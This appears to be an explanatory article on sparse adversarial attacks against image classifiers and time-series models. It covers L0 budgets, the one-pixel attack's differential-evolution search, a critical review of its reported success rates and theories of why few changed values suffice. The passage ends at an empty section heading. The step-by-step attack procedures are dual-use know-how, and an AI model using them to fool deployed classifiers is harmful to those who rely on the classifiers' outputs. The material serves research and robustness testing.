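# Adversarial attacks that change only a few data points

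## What counts as a minimal change to the data

An adversarial attack deliberately alters a machine-learning model's input so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for pictures that an image network misclassified after changes too faint for people to notice. NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, traces the practice back to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004.

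A sparse attack may change only a few values in the input, but it may change each one by a large amount, whereas a dense attack changes nearly every value slightly. Some sparse attacks change a single value, as in the one-pixel attack on image classifiers. The target can be any model whose input is a list of numbers, such as a photograph, a heart trace or a week of electricity readings.

Random noise is rarely as effective as changes computed for a particular network. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. They then computed changes for particular networks. The spread of these changes was roughly 6% of the noise's, yet each network misclassified every digit altered for it.

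### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It computes one score per class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the correct class and $f_j(x)$ is the score for class $j$. Suppose a model monitors a cold store from eight hourly temperature readings. The store is normal, and the model's scores are 2.1 for "normal", 0.9 for "door open" and 0.3 for "compressor fault". The margin is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and an attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

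A forecaster outputs numbers instead of a class. It takes a window of the most recent readings and predicts the ones that follow. For example, it might use the last 96 hours of electricity demand to predict the next 24. There is no margin, so researchers measure an attack by how far it moves the forecast. The attacker also has to work without the true future values, which do not exist yet when the model receives the window.

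The gradient lists, for each input value, the rate at which the output (here, the margin) changes as that value rises. If the entry for the sixth temperature reading is −0.8, then raising that reading by 0.5 degrees should lower the margin by about 0.4. Software computes all the entries in a single backward pass through the network, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary evaluations. The gradient's prediction is exact for a linear model, but in a neural network the slope changes as the input changes, so the prediction is reliable only for small changes.

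### Three measures of size

Subtracting the original input from the altered one gives a list of changes. The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries in that list. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two inputs. The L-infinity size is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The example below makes a tiny change to every one of the cold store's readings, and then a large change to just one.

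| Series | Readings (°C) | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.3, 4.2, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 added to every reading | 4.1, 4.3, 4.2, 4.4, 4.3, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2 | 8 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 added to the sixth reading | 4.0, 4.2, 4.1, 4.3, 4.2, 6.0, 4.1, 4.1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The single large change is smaller by L0 count but larger by L2 and L-infinity size. The L2 comparison also depends on the number of readings. Adding 0.1 to each of 800 readings would give an L2 size of 2.83, which is more than that of the single change, while the L-infinity size would still be 0.1.

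Dense attacks rely on many small changes adding up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how this works in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $w$. Moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon w n$, so many imperceptible changes can have a large combined effect. The paper's fast gradient sign method applies this idea to neural networks by moving every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) used the method on 85 collections of time series and cut a network's accuracy by 43.2% on average. In one example, a slight change to the beans' light spectrum made a network misclassify Robusta coffee as the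 more expensive Arabica. Short series were harder to attack, which fits the linear calculation because they have fewer values to change. A sparse attack has to get the whole effect from a few values.

Those few changes are often large and easy to detect. *AutoAdversary* (2022) notes that changing a handful of pixels is enough if each can change by half the brightness range, but that an observer will spot them, so its attack also caps the size of each change. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) tested an attack that altered 40% of the time steps in energy forecasting data. It needed larger changes per step than the dense version to do slightly less damage, and a detector missed fewer of its altered inputs. In *USAD* (2026), a statistical detector for images reached the maximum detection power of 1.000 in nearly every test with sparse attacks of 10 to 100 pixels.

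The L0 count also has the opposite weakness, because it counts a negligible change the same as a huge one. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer measures of how concentrated the change is. One of these, the Hoyer measure, is 0 when all the changes have equal size and 1 when exactly one value changes. Suppose the sixth temperature reading rises by 2.0 and each of the other seven by 0.001. Including the seven tiny changes raises the L0 count from 1 to 8 but lowers the Hoyer measure only from 1 to 0.998. The L0 count is still the standard limit for sparse attacks, and it suits an attacker who has complete control of a few readings and no control of the rest. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures and cautioned that none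 of them matches human perception perfectly.

### The attacker's problem

The budget $k$ is the largest number of points the attacker may change. Given an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an altered input $x'$ such that

$$m(x') < 0, \qquad |\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\}| \leq k, \qquad a_i \leq x'_i \leq b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The first condition requires the model to err, and the second requires that at most $k$ points differ. The third keeps each value within its allowed range, from $a_i$ to $b_i$. This range is usually 0 to 1 for a pixel, and for a thermometer it is whatever the device can report. A value can change by any amount within its range.

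*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) divides the attacker's problem into choosing which positions to change and choosing the new values to put there. Both are manageable in the cold store. If the thermometer reports −30.0 to 40.0 degrees in steps of 0.1, each of the eight readings has 701 possible values, so an attacker with a budget of one has 8 × 701 = 5,608 inputs to try. With a budget of two, there are 28 pairs of positions and nearly 14 million inputs.

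Images put exhaustive search out of reach. The number of ways to choose $k$ positions out of $n$ is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, so there are 784 ways to choose one pixel, 306,936 ways to choose two and about 80 million ways to choose three. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) gives about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five. A computer that tests a million images a second would need four weeks to try each set of five once. Trying every combination of black and white in those pixels would take 32 times as long, about two and a half years for a single image. A 32 × 32 image has more than 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 pixels, before counting the values each pixel could take.

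A linear model doesn't require this search, because each point contributes separately to the output. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, show that the worst case is the sum of the $k$ largest contributions, so an attacker could sort the points by contribution and change the top $k$. In a neural network, the effect of changing one point depends on the others. The gradient is also a poor substitute for the model, because its error is reliably small only for small steps and a changed pixel can cross its whole range. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that when one pixel changes, the gradient's prediction of the new margin is off by at most $\lambda C/2$, where $C$ is the number of colour values in the pixel and $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient changes.

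The shape of the allowed set also causes trouble. Suppose the budget is one changed reading. An input with a new second reading is allowed, and so is an input with a new sixth reading, but the input halfway between them differs from the original in two readings and is not allowed. Under L2 and L-infinity limits, any point between two allowed inputs is also allowed, a property called convexity. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen describe the set under an L0 limit as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of $k$ positions. Methods that improve an input through small continuous steps work well for dense attacks, but under an L0 limit they can get stuck on a poor choice of positions.

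Some researchers instead look for the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter the decision, as *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) does. *SparseFool* (2018) points out that this leads to NP-hard problems, for which no known method is fast in every case. Exact answers are still possible on a small scale. Deng and colleagues bound the margin for many sets of pixels at once and split a group of sets only when the bound is too loose to be conclusive. On small images, with a limit of five pixels, they verified 87.2% of the candidate cases for fully connected networks, in 75 seconds on average, and 85.9% for convolutional networks.

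Beyond that scale, researchers use search methods that test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Finding a successful attack proves that the model gets that input wrong, but a weak search can miss attacks that exist. Carlini and Wagner therefore treat attacks as giving an upper bound on a model's robustness.

### What one point is

Papers differ in what they count as one change. Some count each number separately, while others count pixels, which in a colour image hold three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of the three differs, and think it makes little sense to let an attacker alter one colour but not another. In sensor data, the unit may be a time step (the readings of all channels at one moment) or a whole channel (one sensor's readings throughout the window).

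| Input | Unit | Numbers in one unit | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 32 × 32 | One number | 1 of 3,072 | 0.03% |
| Colour image, 32 × 32 | One pixel | 3 of 3,072 | 0.10% |
| 96 time steps, 7 channels | One number | 1 of 672 | 0.15% |
| 96 time steps, 7 channels | One time step | 7 of 672 | 1.0% |
| 96 time steps, 7 channels | One channel | 96 of 672 | 14.3% |

Croce and colleagues measured how much the choice of unit matters by running their attack on one network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The network's error rose to 81.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels, but only to 38.3% when it could change 24 single colour values. They call the two settings "not directly comparable".

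Forecasting papers are split in the same way. *Temporally Sparse Attack for Fooling Large Language Models in Time Series Forecasting* limits how many time steps an attack can change, while *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) limits how many whole series it can change and separately caps the size of each change. NIST describes sparse attacks on video that are measured by the number of frames changed, and *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers versions of one attack that are measured in single numbers, pixels or groups of pixels. A budget of five could therefore mean five numbers in one paper and several hundred in another.

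### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute its gradients. NIST regards this as a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and read the outputs. Some systems return their scores, which lets the attacker calculate the margin and see whether a trial change has reduced it. Others return only the predicted class, so most trials show only that the class hasn't changed. Grey-box attacks lie in between; the attacker might know the model's architecture but not its trained weights.

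The white-box assumption is more realistic than it sounds. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attacker with query access can train a substitute model, attack it using its gradients, and then try the result on the real target.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular one. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, altered a varied set of photographs so that a network labelled all of them "ostrich". Targeted attacks are harder. In the cold store, an untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 1.2 between "normal" and "door open". An attacker who wants "compressor fault" starts 1.8 behind "normal" and also has to overtake "door open". Because the difficulty depends heavily on the target class, Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. Against a forecaster,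 a targeted attack aims for a chosen value, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* gives the example of an attacker trying to make the forecast 100 times as large.

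## The one-pixel attack

The fewest pixels an attacker can change in an image is one. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, showed that this can be enough to change a network's answer, and that an attacker can find the pixel without seeing the network's internals. They revised the paper several times before a journal published it in 2019, and some of its main figures changed between versions.

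### An earlier test with random pixels

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) had already measured how often a pixel is critical, meaning that changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. They took 1,000 images from each of four datasets and tested randomly chosen pixels by overwriting them one at a time. At their strongest setting, almost 80% of the pixels they tested in CIFAR-10 images were critical.

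That figure relies on colours that a real image may not be able to contain. Networks usually receive images with the pixel values rescaled to a range that includes zero. The test replaced each value in the chosen pixel with $p$ or $-p$, keeping the original sign. The 80% figure comes from $p = 100$, which can fall far outside the valid range, as Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan acknowledged. Sometimes $p = 1$ was enough, and one such change made the network classify an automobile as a truck.

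Critical pixels were rarer in handwritten digits, where most of the image is background, and in larger photographs of 96 × 96 pixels. The two researchers overwrote 50 pixels at a time in the still larger photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They then built a search that kept every pixel value in range, but it had to change about 30 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Their work did include quantitative results on single pixels, although Su and colleagues later wrote that it had none. Those results were for randomly chosen pixels, not for an attack that searches for the best one.

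### Searching by differential evolution

A 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ colours, so there are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel. Su and colleagues searched them with differential evolution, a general-purpose method from 1997 that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. In the one-pixel attack, each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values.

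1. Draw 400 candidates at random. The positions are spread evenly over the image, and the colour values come from a bell curve centred on 128.
2. Apply each candidate to its own copy of the image and query the network. The candidate's fitness is the probability that the network gives to the target class.
3. For each candidate, now called a parent, make one child out of randomly chosen members of the population.
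4. Query the network with the child's pixel in place. The fitter of parent and child survives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the target's probability passes 90%.

The rule for making a child is

$$c = x_{r_1} + F\,(x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}), \qquad F = 0.5,$$

where $x_{r_1}$, $x_{r_2}$ and $x_{r_3}$ are three different candidates. The child starts from the first candidate and moves by half the difference between the other two. Here is one update with made-up numbers:

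| | Column | Row | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_{r_1}$ | 12 | 9 | 200 | 16 | 30 |
| $x_{r_2}$ | 20 | 14 | 180 | 200 | 90 |
| $x_{r_3}$ | 14 | 6 | 100 | 220 | 50 |
| Half of $x_{r_2} - x_{r_3}$ | 3 | 4 | 40 | −10 | 20 |
| Child | 15 | 13 | 240 | 6 | 50 |

The child is a bright red pixel at column 15, row 13. Suppose the image shows a cat, the target class is "dog", and the parent's pixel gives "dog" a probability of 0.08. The child replaces the parent if its pixel raises that probability to 0.21, but not if it gives only 0.05. The parent's five numbers don't affect the child, because the attack leaves out crossover, a common step in differential evolution that copies some of the parent's values into the child.

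Taking differences between candidates adjusts the step size automatically. At first the candidates are spread across the image, so the differences are large and the children land far apart. Once the surviving candidates cluster around a promising pixel and colour, the differences shrink and the search makes finer adjustments. Each child competes only with its own parent, so one good candidate can't replace the whole population at once.

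The first version and the February 2018 version by Su and colleagues both have a plus sign inside the bracket, while the later text has a minus sign. The plus is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus, the children's values would average twice the population's, so a population with an average red value of 128 would have children averaging 256, above the maximum of 255.

### What the search costs and needs

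One attempt can use 400 queries for the first population and 400 in each of 100 rounds:

$$400 + 100 \times 400 = 40{,}400.$$

That is about one in 425,000 of the possible one-pixel changes. A failed attempt runs for the full 100 rounds, but Su and colleagues report that successful ones took fewer queries, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 depending on which of three CIFAR-10 networks they attacked. Torchattacks, a library of attack code, searches much less by default, using 10 candidates and 10 rounds, or about 110 queries. A network that withstands this default version may still be vulnerable to the published one.

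The attack doesn't use gradients, which helps when a network assigns a probability of 1 to its answer and leaves no usable gradient. In the first version of the paper, Su and colleagues report that a few rounds of evolution easily fooled the network in such cases. The attacker does need the probabilities, because the predicted class alone wouldn't show which failed candidates came closest to succeeding.

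Differential evolution is not guaranteed to find the best solution, so it can miss a pixel change that would fool the model. The method is not specific to images. For a series of sensor readings, a candidate could be a time step and a new value, and researchers have since used differential evolution against forecasting models.

### The results

Su and colleagues trained three convolutional networks to classify CIFAR-10 images: an all-convolutional network, Network in Network and VGG16. Convolutional networks pass small filters across an image to detect local patterns. For each network, the researchers drew 500 images at random. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so they made nine attempts on each image, one for each wrong class. They counted the untargeted attack on an image as a success if any of the nine attempts succeeded.

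These images came from a test set that Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, prepared for its CIFAR-10 contest. Su and colleagues later repeated the experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test set, using 500 images for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The Kaggle columns below give the February 2018 figures.

| Network | Kaggle set, untargeted | Kaggle set, targeted | Original set, untargeted | Original set, targeted |
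|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 3.41% |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 4.78% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 5.63% |

The targeted rates measure how much control the attacker has over the network's answer. On the Kaggle set, the rate was 19.82%, so the attack could move an image to an average of 1.8 of the nine wrong classes. For the same kind of network on the original set, the average was only 0.3.

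Some target classes were much easier to reach than others. The attack often got cat images classified as dogs but rarely as automobiles. In one extreme case, it moved a dog image to each of the other nine classes by changing one pixel each time. On the Kaggle images, the attack changed each colour value of the chosen pixel by 123 to 145 on average, about half the full range.

Allowing more pixels made the attack stronger. In the first version of their paper, Su and colleagues compared changing one, three and five pixels, using 1,000 images and a single all-convolutional network. Untargeted success rose from 73.8% to 82.0% and then 87.3%, while targeted success rose from 23.46% to 35.52% and then 42.78%. The later version reports untargeted rates of 86.53% for three pixels and 86.34% for five, but according to the caption, they come from different networks, so they don't show whether the extra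 pixels helped.

Su and colleagues also compared differential evolution with random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle set. Random changes succeeded on 49.70% of images for the all-convolutional network, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16. Differential evolution did better on all three, most clearly on VGG16. It is unclear how much of this advantage comes from the method itself, because the paper describes 100 random trials per image but also states that both methods used 80,000 evaluations, nearly twice the maximum for one run of differential evolution.

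On ImageNet, the attack targeted AlexNet, a network from 2012, using images of 227 × 227 pixels. The search minimized the probability of the correct class instead of maximizing that of a chosen wrong class. It succeeded on 16.04% of 105 images. In those cases, AlexNet assigned the winning wrong class an average probability of only 22.91%. The search space was about 50 times larger than for CIFAR-10, but the query limit was the same, so the search may have missed pixel changes that would have worked on some of the other images.

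### Why the figure near 70% overstates the case

The attack is often cited as succeeding on about 70% of images, but the exact figure depends on the version of Su and colleagues' paper. It is 73.8% for one network in the first version, and an average over three networks in the next two, at 68.36% in February 2018 and 67.97% in the later text. The drop between those two averages comes entirely from Network in Network, whose result fell from 72.85% to 71.66%. The ImageNet success rate fell much more, from 41.22% of 600 images in the February 2018 version to well under half that rate in the later one.

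All the averages near 68% come from Kaggle's images. Su and colleagues called them the CIFAR-10 test set in the February 2018 version, but two of its three success rates reappear unchanged in the later text, which names Kaggle as the source. Kaggle's set has 300,000 images, but the contest scores only 10,000 of them, according to *Image Classification (CIFAR-10) on Kaggle*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. A random draw of 500 would contain about 17 scored images. Su and colleagues inspected the set and found images with rotation, clipping, blurring and a few random bad pixels. They present this as a realistic test, since images in practice can contain unknown noise. But a network is likely to be less confident about a damaged image, so a smaller change is enough to alter its answer.

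The two experiments also selected images differently. On the original set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they used every image and treated the network's own prediction as the true label, so some successful attacks changed an answer that was already wrong. This probably explains only a small part of the gap. If the all-convolutional network's stated accuracy of 85.6% holds for the Kaggle images, and the attack succeeded on every misclassified one, removing those images would lower the success rate from 68.71% to about 63%, still far above the 22.60% on the original set. The researchers had also retrained the networks with small changes, so the images may not account for all of the remaining difference.

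Making nine attempts per image affects the number of queries more than the success rate. An attacker who tries every target may need 9 × 40,400 = 363,600 queries for one image. The 70% figure counts an image as a success if any of the nine targets worked, while the success rates for reaching a chosen target were between 17% and 23%. Counting any of the nine is a fair way to measure an untargeted attack, and Su and colleagues checked it on the original set by running a search that accepted any wrong class. The two methods gave 22.67% and 22.60% for the all-convolutional network. For Network in Network, the nine-target count was lower, at 32.00% against 35.20%.

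Even the lower figures are for very small images. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.002% of a 227 × 227 one. In the later text, Su and colleagues also compare the one-pixel attack with attacks that change more of the image. On Network in Network, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's search succeeded on 97.89% of images by changing an average of 33 pixels, and the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 93.67% by changing all 1,024. Su and colleagues conclude that one pixel is enough for most natural images, but their own success rates in this comparison, 35.20% and 31.40%, contradict that.

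The programmer Hyperparticle independently tested the attack in *one pixel attack keras*, a public reimplementation, and got results closer to those from the original set. The test used 100 CIFAR-10 images per network, with 400 candidates and up to 75 rounds. The table gives the untargeted success rates.

| Network | Accuracy without attack | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% | 93% |
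| All-convolutional | 88.8% | 13% | 58% | 63% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% | 73% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% | 79% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% | 69% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% | 65% |

With only 100 images, a rate near 34% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The result for Network in Network is still close to the 35.20% that Su and colleagues found on the original set. Only LeNet, the oldest and least accurate of these networks, comes near 70% with one pixel. More accurate networks weren't always harder to fool, since ResNet was more accurate than the all-convolutional network but easier to fool.

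Changing three pixels succeeded far more often than changing one on every network in the table. For DenseNet, the success rate then fell by two points from three pixels to five. A perfect search on the same images couldn't do worse with five, because an attacker allowed to change five pixels can always change only three. The actual search may have done worse because each five-pixel candidate has 25 numbers to set, and the search had no extra rounds. Differences between samples of 100 images could also explain the drop.

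Su and colleagues attacked networks that date from 2012 to 2014, and there is still little evidence about newer designs. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) covers 32 studies and finds that research still concentrates on convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another, but none of the 32 studies measured whether this protects them against a one-pixel change. The one-pixel attack is no longer the strongest test for any of these networks, since later methods such as the random search by Croce and colleagues find sparse changes more effectively.

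## Why a few values can be enough

A sparse attack succeeds when changing a few input values is enough to overcome the model's margin. This depends on how the model's sensitivity is distributed across its inputs and how far each value can change.

### A linear example

Suppose a linear model takes four values and has a margin of 1.2, as in the cold store example. Lowering a value reduces the margin by the size of the change times that value's weight. If the weights are 0.2, 0.1, 3 and 0.1, lowering the third value by 0.4 removes the entire margin (3 × 0.4 = 1.2), and lowering it any further makes the model err.

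Now suppose that all four weights are 0.85 and that no value can change by more than 1. Changing one value can remove at most 0.85, so the attacker needs to change two, which can remove up to 1.70. The table shows how many values the attacker has to change in each model under different limits.

| Largest change allowed in one value | Weights 0.2, 0.1, 3, 0.1 | Four weights of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
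| 0.35 | no attack works | no attack works |
| 0.36 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

Sparse attacks are easy when the sensitivity is concentrated in a few values or when the allowed range is wide. If the range is wide enough, changing one value works even when the weights are equal. The range also matters in real networks. The single-pixel changes that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested worked most often when the new colours could fall far outside the valid range.

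### Many small changes or a few large ones

In the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of a dense attack depends on the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 3.4 in both example models, so a dense attack defeats either one once it can move every value by more than 1.2 / 3.4, or about 0.35. The effect of a sparse attack depends on the few largest weights, so the two models differ in how well they resist it, even though they resist a dense attack equally well.

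The difference grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99%. If all 784 weights had the same size, a sparse attack would have to move 196 pixels across the whole range to shift the score as far. It needs fewer only to the extent that some weights are larger than others.

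Experiments partly support the linear account. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different penalties on large weights and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The penalty affected how confident the networks were under attack, but no setting consistently kept accuracy higher. They concluded that linearity alone doesn't explain the lost accuracy. The test is indirect, because the penalty makes a network's weights smaller without making the network less linear.

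*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compares few large changes with many small ones more directly. It starts with attacks under an L1 limit, which caps the total size of all the changes but lets the attacker divide that total among a few values or many, and then adds a cap on each single change. In the linear example with one weight of 3, this second cap would weaken the attack, because the attacker would have to use most of the total on values with weights of 0.1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the cap would make no difference as long as there were enough values to change.

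Real networks behaved more like the model with equal weights. Shirian and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, all with normally trained networks. When they capped each change at 32/255 of the range or less, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success rate. In one case, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image could total at most 4, where turning one black pixel white counts as 3 (1 for each of its three colours). With a cap of 16/255, the attack had to change at least 64 colour values instead of 4 to use the full total, but its success rate fell only from 96.04% to 92.65%.

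Most of these networks are therefore sensitive to many values at once, and an attacker can exploit that with small changes. This fits the one-pixel results on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where the attack failed on most images. A sparse attack works only if a few pixels in the image have unusual influence or the margin is small.

### An argument from the number of classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that sparse adversarial examples follow from the geometry of neural networks. They estimate that an attacker can make a network output any chosen class by changing about as many input values as there are classes. They call the number of changed values the Hamming distance, another name for the L0 count.

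One argument begins with flat boundaries that cut the input space into regions. Each boundary has a linear expression that is positive on one side and negative on the other, so 20 boundaries can define about a million regions, one for each pattern of 20 signs. Changing one input value moves all 20 expressions, some up and some down. If each expression moves toward its sign in the target region, a large enough change in that value will reach the region.

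A match for one input is a matter of luck, and with random boundaries it takes about a million inputs to expect one. Combining two inputs in different proportions gives 40 patterns instead of two, and there are many pairs to choose from. For $h$ boundaries and $k$ changed inputs, Shamir and colleagues estimate that the number of inputs $n$ has to exceed

$$\frac{2^{h/k}}{h^{(k-1)/k}}.$$

With 20 boundaries, the formula gives about a million inputs for $k = 1$, 229 for $k = 2$ and 14 for $k = 3$. It treats different sets of inputs as independent, so it is not a proof. In a test with 250 inputs, pairs of inputs reached about 35% of the sign patterns, half of what they would reach if they were independent, although the share rose quickly as the researchers added inputs.

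The second part of the argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative number and leave a positive one unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions, and its slope changes only where a unit switches on or off. For a network with $q$ classes, the attack works as follows:

1. Choose any input from the target class and draw a straight line to it from the original input. The network turns this line into a path of scores, which ends at the target input's scores.
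2. Choose any $q$ input values to change and freeze all the others.
3. Calculate how each chosen value affects each of the $q$ scores at the current point. This gives $q$ linear equations in $q$ unknowns. Solve them for the changes that move the scores along the path.
4. Apply the changes until a ReLU unit switches, then recalculate the equations and continue.
5. Stop when the scores equal those of the target input.

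The attack may take thousands of steps, but it always changes the same $q$ values, so the L0 count never exceeds $q$. This does not limit the L2 size, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

The path can also get stuck. Crossing into a new region may reverse the required direction and send the attack back, or the steps may shrink towards zero before the path ends. Changing one more value lets the attack go around such points, so Shamir and colleagues predict a distance of $q + 1$. They argue that the extra value always prevents the reversals, but they leave open whether it always prevents the shrinking steps.

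They tested the prediction on a small network for handwritten digits, with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. They chose the 11 pixels ($q + 1$ for ten classes) that vary most across the training images and ran 1,000 randomized attempts. Many attempts failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into every other digit by changing only those 11 pixels. They found no such examples with 10 pixels.

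This number applies to an attack that controls the network's whole output, reproducing all ten scores of the target input. An ordinary attacker only has to raise one wrong class's score above the correct one's, so one-pixel successes on ten-class networks are compatible with the argument. Li and colleagues found that digit classifiers became less robust as classes were added, which is also compatible. Each added class gave their untargeted dense attack another wrong answer to reach, whereas it gives the attack of Shamir and colleagues another score to control.

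A more serious limitation is that the argument lets input values be any real number, so, as Shamir and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't apply directly to images. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that if an attack changes only a fixed number of inputs, at least one change has to grow in proportion to the square root of the total number of inputs. For an image with 784 pixels, the square root is 28, but a pixel's value can change by at most 1. The estimate gives a rate of growth, not an exact size, but it shows why a few changes may be enough in theory and still be impossible in a valid image. If a one-pixel attack succeeds within the valid range, either the pixel must have far more influence than it would if influence were spread evenly, or the margin must be small.

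Shamir later proposed a different explanation with Melamed and BenShmuel in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They argue that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that training bends the network's decision boundary until it runs almost along this surface, with shallow dimples around the training images. A short step away from the surface then crosses the boundary. In their experiments, the part of an attack perpendicular to the estimated surface was almost enough to change the class, while the part along the surface barely affected the scores.

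This model explains why dense changes can be tiny and look like noise. It measures changes by L2 size and uses two classes, so it doesn't correct the 2019 estimate or give a new number of pixels. In a talk on the work, *A New Theory of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir also presented it as a new theory, not a revision.

### How one pixel's change spreads

In a convolutional network, the effect of changing one pixel spreads from layer to layer. The changed pixel alters a filter's output for every small patch that contains it. With 3 × 3 filters, the change can reach a 3 × 3 area after one layer and a 5 × 5 area after two. A change to a pixel near the centre can reach all of a 32 × 32 image after 16 layers, or sooner if the network shrinks the image along the way.

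Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, traced this spread with what they call propagation maps. They ran the original and altered images through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and subtracted the filter outputs at each layer. The map for layer $i$ shows the largest difference at each position over all the filters $j$:

$$P_i = \max_j \left| F_{i,j} - F'_{i,j} \right|$$

where $F_{i,j}$ is the filter's output for the original image and $F'_{i,j}$ is its output for the altered one. In a successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

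A difference can spread through the network without changing the class, however. In one failed attack, the difference spread at least as strongly as in the successful one, and the network's confidence in the right answer fell from 99% to 52%. In another, a similar spread lowered the confidence only from 100% to 99%. The average size of the difference at each layer was also similar in successful and failed attacks. The margin depends on which features change and in which direction, but the maps don't show direction because they use absolute values.

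Vargas and Su also tested whether the exact pixel matters. They ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 images, then applied each successful colour change to a randomly chosen adjacent pixel instead, and separately to a random pixel from anywhere in the image.

| Network | Original attack | Same change, adjacent pixel | Same change, random pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 59% | 33.1% | 4.9% |
| ResNet | 33% | 31.3% | 3.1% |

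The last two columns are shares of the successful attacks (2,934 on LeNet and 1,638 on ResNet). Moving the change by one pixel preserved nearly a third of the successes. On ResNet, this was about ten times as many as moving it to a random position preserved. Vargas and Su conclude that the weakness lies in receptive fields, the small patches that filters process together, rather than in single pixels. Overlapping patches explain why neighbouring pixels share a weakness, but about two-thirds of the one-pixel moves failed, so the exact position still matters a lot.

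Kotyan and Vargas (2021) suggested in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* that a changed pixel works by disturbing which parts of the image most influence the network's output. They examined this with saliency maps, which show the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel. After a pixel attack, the most influential region shifted towards the changed pixels or away from them, while a dense attack made the map more diffuse. Their evidence is maps for example images, and the shift could be an effect of the new prediction rather than its cause.

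### How one time step reaches the whole output

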